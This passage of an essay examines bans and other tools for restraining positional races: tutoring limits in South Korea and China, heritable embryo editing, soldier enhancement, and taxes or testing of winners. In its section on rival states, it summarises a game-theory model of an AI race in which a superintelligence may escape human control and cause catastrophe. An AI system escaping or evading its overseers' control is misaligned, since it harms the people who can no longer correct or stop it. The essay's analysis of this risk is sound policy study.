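The government relaxed the ban in stages, especially after the country became a democracy in 1987. In 1998 the president of Seoul National University resigned after it came out that his wife had arranged tutoring for their daughter's entrance exam. In 2000 the Constitutional Court struck down the ban because it "infringes upon the basic rights of the people to educate their children" (quoted in the Cato Institute's *You'll never guess what South Korea frowns upon*).

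The share of school-age students attending cram schools rose from 6 percent in 1979 to 59 percent by 1997 and 75 percent by 2008. Most of that growth came before the court's decision, so the decision can't have caused it. The earlier loosening of the ban probably contributed, but incomes were also rising, and parents had more to fear as the gap between good and bad jobs widened.

Since 2006 the government has pushed for curfews on cram schools, which must close by 10 p.m. in Seoul. One interviewee in *Locked in* said that some schools turn off the lights, while others teach students on a bus driving along the motorway. The Constitutional Court has upheld limits on teaching hours, so under Korean law the state can limit this competition but can't ban it.

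South Korean families' spending on private education fell to about 27.5 trillion won in 2025, and the share of students taking part fell from 80 percent the year before to 75.7 percent (The Financial News, 2026). Analysts attribute the drop in spending to fewer students and weaker household finances (The Financial News, *Households Earning 8 Million Won a Month Spend 662,000 Won*, 2026), so it is weak evidence that parents feel less pressure. Among families with unmarried children, education costs rose 7.1 percent while disposable income fell 2.9 percent (The Korea Daily, *Private Education Costs*, 2026).

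More than eight in ten Seoul parents who pay for tutoring say the cost causes them stress, but fewer than one in twenty plan to spend less, according to Edaily's *서울 학부모 10명 중 8명은 “사교육비 부담”* (2026). One would expect this from parents in a prisoner's dilemma, but they might instead resent the price of something they think is worth buying, as people do with rent. Asking them whether they would stop if every other family did would help distinguish these explanations.

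*Locked in* argues that a system of cram schools becomes harder to undo as it grows. The schools employ many people, public school teachers get used to being treated as second best, and parents come to see the lessons as normal. If this also applies to enhancement, preventing a race would be easier than ending one.

### China's restrictions of 2021

China regulated tutoring companies. *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules, which limited homework and restricted academic tutoring for children in grades 1 to 9. Tutoring companies had to become nonprofits and could not advertise, raise money on the stock market, or teach on weekends, on holidays or after 8:30 p.m. Within a year, the number of registered tutoring institutions fell by more than 90 percent.

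What happened to tutoring itself is less clear. Liu and colleagues surveyed 10,120 mothers in late 2023 and asked about each year since 2019. They measured how strictly each city enforced the rules by counting official documents and news articles that mentioned things such as inspections, blacklists and violations. Children in stricter cities were 2 to 6.6 percentage points more likely to have tutoring than children in the least strict cities, and their families spent 18 to 62 percent more on it. Most of the increase was in individual lessons, which are harder to police than classes.

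*The Impact of the “Double Reduction” Policy on the Participation and Expenditure* (Pang, Xue and Xiao, 2024) used a national survey and found that the policy reduced participation in academic tutoring and spending on it, except among families of high social status. Another household survey, summarized in Caixin Global's *Policies to level education playing field backfire, study finds* (2024), also found that academic tutoring fell overall while rich families kept using expensive underground services.

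The results could differ partly because Liu and colleagues compare strict cities with lax ones. Tutoring could have fallen in both, but less in the strict ones, although the mothers in their survey reported more of it over time. Articles about violations may also be most common where illegal tutoring is growing fastest, which would make strict enforcement look like the cause of the growth. An overall fall in academic tutoring therefore seems somewhat better supported than a rise.

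According to the studies, the rules restrained the rich least. In Liu and colleagues' survey, the poorest quarter of families did not buy more tutoring, and their children fell in the class rankings. The average ranking did not change, but it is a poor measure of how much children learned, because one child can rise only if another falls. The South China Morning Post's *China's education reforms were meant to lower costs* describes a mother named Tan, who works in Guangzhou while her children live in a distant county. She said she could neither find a tutor nor afford one.

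Some of the money moved elsewhere. Caixin Global's *From cram schools to smart tablets, AI fuels China's new edtech boom* (2026) reports that overall family spending on education did not decline, and that the market for learning tablets and similar devices doubled from 25.2 billion yuan in 2020 to 51.2 billion in 2023. The pandemic may explain part of that growth.

The state oversees university admissions in both China and South Korea, but neither the Chinese rules nor the Korean curfew used that power to enforce the limits on tutoring. They punished people who sold lessons, whereas anti-doping rules punish the competitor. A student who took illegal lessons could still sit the exam and win a university place.

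### Heritable gene editing

Changes made to an embryo's DNA can pass to later generations. Since He Jiankui's experiment in 2018, most scientists and companies have avoided starting pregnancies with edited embryos. In the United States, federal law prevents the FDA from considering trials that would start such pregnancies, according to Particle News' *Altman and Armstrong back embryo editing startup Preventive*.

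Three scientific and industry bodies repeated their call for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Smith and Hunt call for the same moratorium in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026), arguing that editing is unsafe, medically unnecessary and ethically unsettled. One of the dangers is mosaicism, in which only some of a child's cells carry the edit.

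Several startups have pushed in the other direction, including Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio (Undark, 2026). Two of the three have closed, which a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes to money problems and internal conflict. Legal barriers may have contributed indirectly, since investors are wary of a product that nobody can sell. Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, now runs Origin Genomics, which hopes to show that editing disease-causing genes out of embryos is safe (Stein, 2026).

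The rules seem to have shaped what companies do. Preventive says it is doing only preclinical research and is not preparing a pregnancy. But Bootstrap Bio considered holding trials in Honduras, where it might have avoided American rules, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*.

This is a weak test of whether people can restrain a race, because nobody can yet offer parents a proven advantage for their child. If someone could, excluding people who had been edited would be unfair. A sports federation can ban a cyclist who chose to take EPO, but an employer that turned away an edited 22-year-old would be punishing that person for their parents' decision. Authorities could punish clinics and parents instead, though both may be in another country.

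### When parents' choices add up

In a 2013 talk at Oxford, part of the *Uehiro Special Double Seminar*, the philosopher Chris Gyngell examined the "genetic supermarket", in which parents choose their children's genes with little state interference. Choices that make sense for each family could then harm everyone, a collective action problem. Gyngell argued that this problem could arise with genes for immunity and some mental abilities, but probably not with genes for height. In a later paper, Gyngell and Thomas Douglas included height and argued that there was a plausible initial case for state intervention.

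Such a problem can arise without rivalry. Suppose nearly all parents choose the gene variant that best protects their children against today's viruses. Each child benefits, but a new virus that gets past that variant could infect almost everybody. The remedy would be to preserve variety, perhaps by limiting how many parents can choose the same variant. A total ban would go further than necessary.

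Enhancing height is closer to a race. In *Arguing in My Spare Time* (2002), the economist Arnold Kling, who is short and has short daughters, writes that he would rather live in a world where nobody alters height than have the power to produce tall children. He makes the same point about steroids in baseball and prep courses for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. He would still allow genetic engineering to prevent diseases such as leukemia.

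Kling was responding to Gregory Stock's book *Redesigning Humans*, which argues that genetic engineering is inevitable because it differs only in degree from things people already accept. Someone who wears glasses, for example, has little reason to object to genes for better eyesight. Stock is right that there is no sharp natural boundary, but laws often draw lines without one. The curfew for Korean students can be useful even though 10 p.m. is an arbitrary cutoff.

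### Rival states and enhanced soldiers

Armed forces have given soldiers stimulants for decades, and American pilots have taken dextroamphetamine on long missions. In 2020 a French military ethics committee approved research on enhancing soldiers, partly to keep France from falling behind, though it ruled out changes that would weaken a soldier's control over the use of force. British and German defense planners warned in a 2021 report on human augmentation that adversaries might not share their ethical limits. These are signs that states fear a race, not evidence that enhanced soldiers would win wars.

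An agreement to abstain from enhancing soldiers would meet almost none of the five conditions. Compliance would be hard to verify, because satellite images can show missile silos but not the pills in a barracks. No organization controls who may fight a war, and Haiden argues that no authority above the states can enforce a rule on them. Soldiers would bear most of the harm from enhancement while their governments benefited, much as East German officials gained from drugs that damaged the athletes.

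States might find it easier to agree on slowing AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to build superintelligence or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control and causing a catastrophe for both states. The model sets the value of a safe win at 1 and the harm from the catastrophe at *C*.

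If the states are equally capable and one of them pauses, the other does best to pause too when *C* is at least

(*W* ÷ 0.3) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) − 1

Here *W* is the advantage of winning over losing safely, on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. If *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6, so a catastrophe has to be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Greater uncertainty makes racing less certain to bring victory, which lowers the threshold to about 0.8 when σ is 0.2.

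But if the other state is racing, pausing is better only when *C* is above about 8.9. When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is therefore a stag hunt, in which each state would pause if it trusted the other to pause, and race otherwise.

Agreement is harder when one state is ahead. Suppose *W* and σ are still 1 and 0.1, and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states followed the same policy. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other state races, because the other state would have little chance of catching up if it paused too.

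Roussel and colleagues point to open letters, polls and international summits as signs that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. This evidence is fairly weak, because nobody can measure *C* and a government can sign a declaration while funding the race. The model also assumes only two states, and Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more.

The argument also doesn't apply well to enhanced soldiers. A superintelligence that escaped control would threaten both countries, whereas a drug that ruins a soldier's health harms only the side that uses it. So a government that cares little about its soldiers would have no selfish reason to avoid using such a drug.

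In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argues that global coordination may be the only way to control competition of this kind. He calls this arrangement a "singleton", a single authority at the highest level that can enforce its decisions everywhere. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or a set of international rules with effective enforcement. It would deal with the problem of outsiders by covering everyone.

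A world authority, or singleton, would also be dangerous because nobody could leave its jurisdiction, whereas a cyclist who thinks WADA is corrupt can take another job. Bostrom has acknowledged that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. East Germany and Russia corrupted their own drug testing even though international bodies were watching, and a singleton would have no one above it to investigate. A treaty limited to one technology, with inspectors from several rival countries, would be much less dangerous, though also easier to leave.

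### Comparing the tools

A ban is only one way to reduce the pressure to enhance. Recall the sixty analysts competing for ten jobs, where taking the pill raises an analyst's chance of staying by about 8 percentage points and the job pays $50,000 a year more than the next best option. The figures below show what the pill would be worth to an analyst under different policies, before its price and health risks:

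| Policy | If the others abstain | If the others take the pill |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4,170 | $4,170 |
| Ban with a $10,000 fine and a 20% chance of being caught | $2,170 | $2,170 |
| 22% tax on the extra $50,000 | $3,250 | $3,250 |
| $25,000 a year for those who lose their jobs | $2,080 | $2,080 |
| Test only the ten who keep their jobs, catching 40% of users | −$830 | $830 |

**Testing the winners.** The last row adapts Berentsen's idea of punishing only winners. An analyst who fails the test loses the job. If the others abstain, a detection rate above one third is enough to deter an analyst from taking the pill, but if they all take it, the rate has to exceed one half, ignoring the vacancies that failed tests create. This fits the argument in *Locked in* that a race is easier to prevent than to end. Testing ten people is also much less intrusive than testing sixty, though an honest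 analyst could still lose a job because of a false positive.

**Separate leagues.** Kling suggests letting students swear that they have not taken an SAT course and scoring them separately from those who have. Catching liars would require random spying. Sport already has something similar in the Enhanced Games, which exist alongside ordinary competitions. At work, a firm could advertise that its staff don't take enhancement drugs, but this would protect the staff only if customers would pay for it.

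**Limits on employers.** A law could forbid employers to require a drug or an implant. Wisconsin has prohibited forced microchip implants since 2006. Such a law would help someone like Vande Velde, whose boss demanded that he dope, and would still let people choose enhancement for themselves. But it would do nothing about pressure from colleagues, so the pill would still be worth $4,170. Limits on working hours might do more, because a drug that keeps people awake is less useful if everyone has to go home at six. Employees could get around such limits by working in secret, as the Korean cram schools do.

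*Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2024) models parents who care how their children's education compares with that of other children. It estimates that South Korea's fertility rate would be 28 percent higher without this concern about status. In the model, the best policy for the current generation is a 22 percent tax on education spending combined with moderate payments to families with children. This would cut education spending by 39 percent and raise fertility by about 11 percent.

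A tax on enhancement still lets people buy an enhancement they value for its own sake. But the government can only tax spending it can observe, and underground tutors and pill dealers don't report their sales. Taxing the winners' higher pay avoids this problem but also taxes people who won by working well.

**Reducing the pressure.** Abolishing one contest does little to reduce pressure if the next one has the same prize. South Korea abolished entrance exams for most middle and high schools in the 1960s and 1970s, partly to reduce tutoring. *Does policy matter in shadow education spending?* (2010) found that equalizing high schools reduced families' spending slightly, and more for poorer families. Politicians interviewed for *Locked in* thought the change had mostly moved the competition to the university entrance exam.

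Income support makes losing a job less frightening, and it doesn't require anyone to detect drug use. In the example, giving $25,000 a year to each person who loses a job halves the pill's value, about as much as the ban does. This would cost far more than the ban, at $1.25 million a year for fifty people, but it would also help people who never considered taking a drug.

Slower deployment of AI could increase or reduce the pressure to enhance. If the insurer still cuts sixty jobs to ten but the remaining jobs last longer, the pill becomes worth more and the pressure grows. If slower deployment lets the insurer reduce its staff through retirements, nobody has to outrank a colleague to keep a job, and the pressure largely disappears. The pressure depends on how many people compete for the remaining jobs and how much they lose if they fail to get one.

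### Is a ban justified?

The case for a ban usually starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody enhanced themselves. The philosopher Thomas Petersen objects that this assumes harm without proving it. Some doping may be harmless, at least in small doses, and sport accepts plenty of injuries from training and competition. Supporters could propose banning only harmful drugs, but that would not justify the present rules, because the World Anti-Doping Agency can list a substance without showing that it is dangerous.

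Petersen also questions whether the advantages cancel out. Some people respond to a drug more than others. Suppose Ada and Bea are equal when clean, but Ada wins 70 percent of races when both are doped. If the prize is 100 and doping does each of them harm worth 10, Ada expects 60 when both dope and Bea expects 20. Each would expect 50 in a clean sport. Ada would then oppose a ban, so not everyone prefers one.

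The ban would still raise their combined payoff from 80 to 100, because Ada's gain from doping comes entirely at Bea's expense. Petersen's objection shows that the argument for a ban needs evidence about each drug and can't rest on unanimous consent. It doesn't show that bans are wrong when a drug is clearly harmful and its benefits are mostly positional.

Another objection to a ban is that adults should decide what to do with their own bodies. The usual reply is that an analyst isn't really free to refuse a drug if keeping the job depends on what colleagues take. But a ban also stops people who would take the drug without any rivals, perhaps to finish a novel. It makes sense to try protecting people from employers' demands first, because that restricts liberty much less than drug-testing everyone. The argument for liberty is also weaker when parents choose for a child, who has to live with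 the result.

The absolute benefits of enhancement are probably the best reason to avoid broad bans. If a drug helped researchers find cures, patients would gain even if no researcher overtook another. Kim and colleagues find a similar problem with their education tax, which benefits the current generation but may leave later generations worse off because people learn less. Sparrow, who argues for prohibition, already allows for such benefits.

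Regulators would have to weigh those benefits against the positional costs before knowing how people will use an enhancement. They could limit mistakes by giving each ban an expiration date, so that its supporters would have to present new evidence to renew it. For a drug that people can stop taking, it may be reasonable to allow use while researchers study the effects. Heritable gene editing deserves more caution, because nobody can withdraw it from the people who inherit it.
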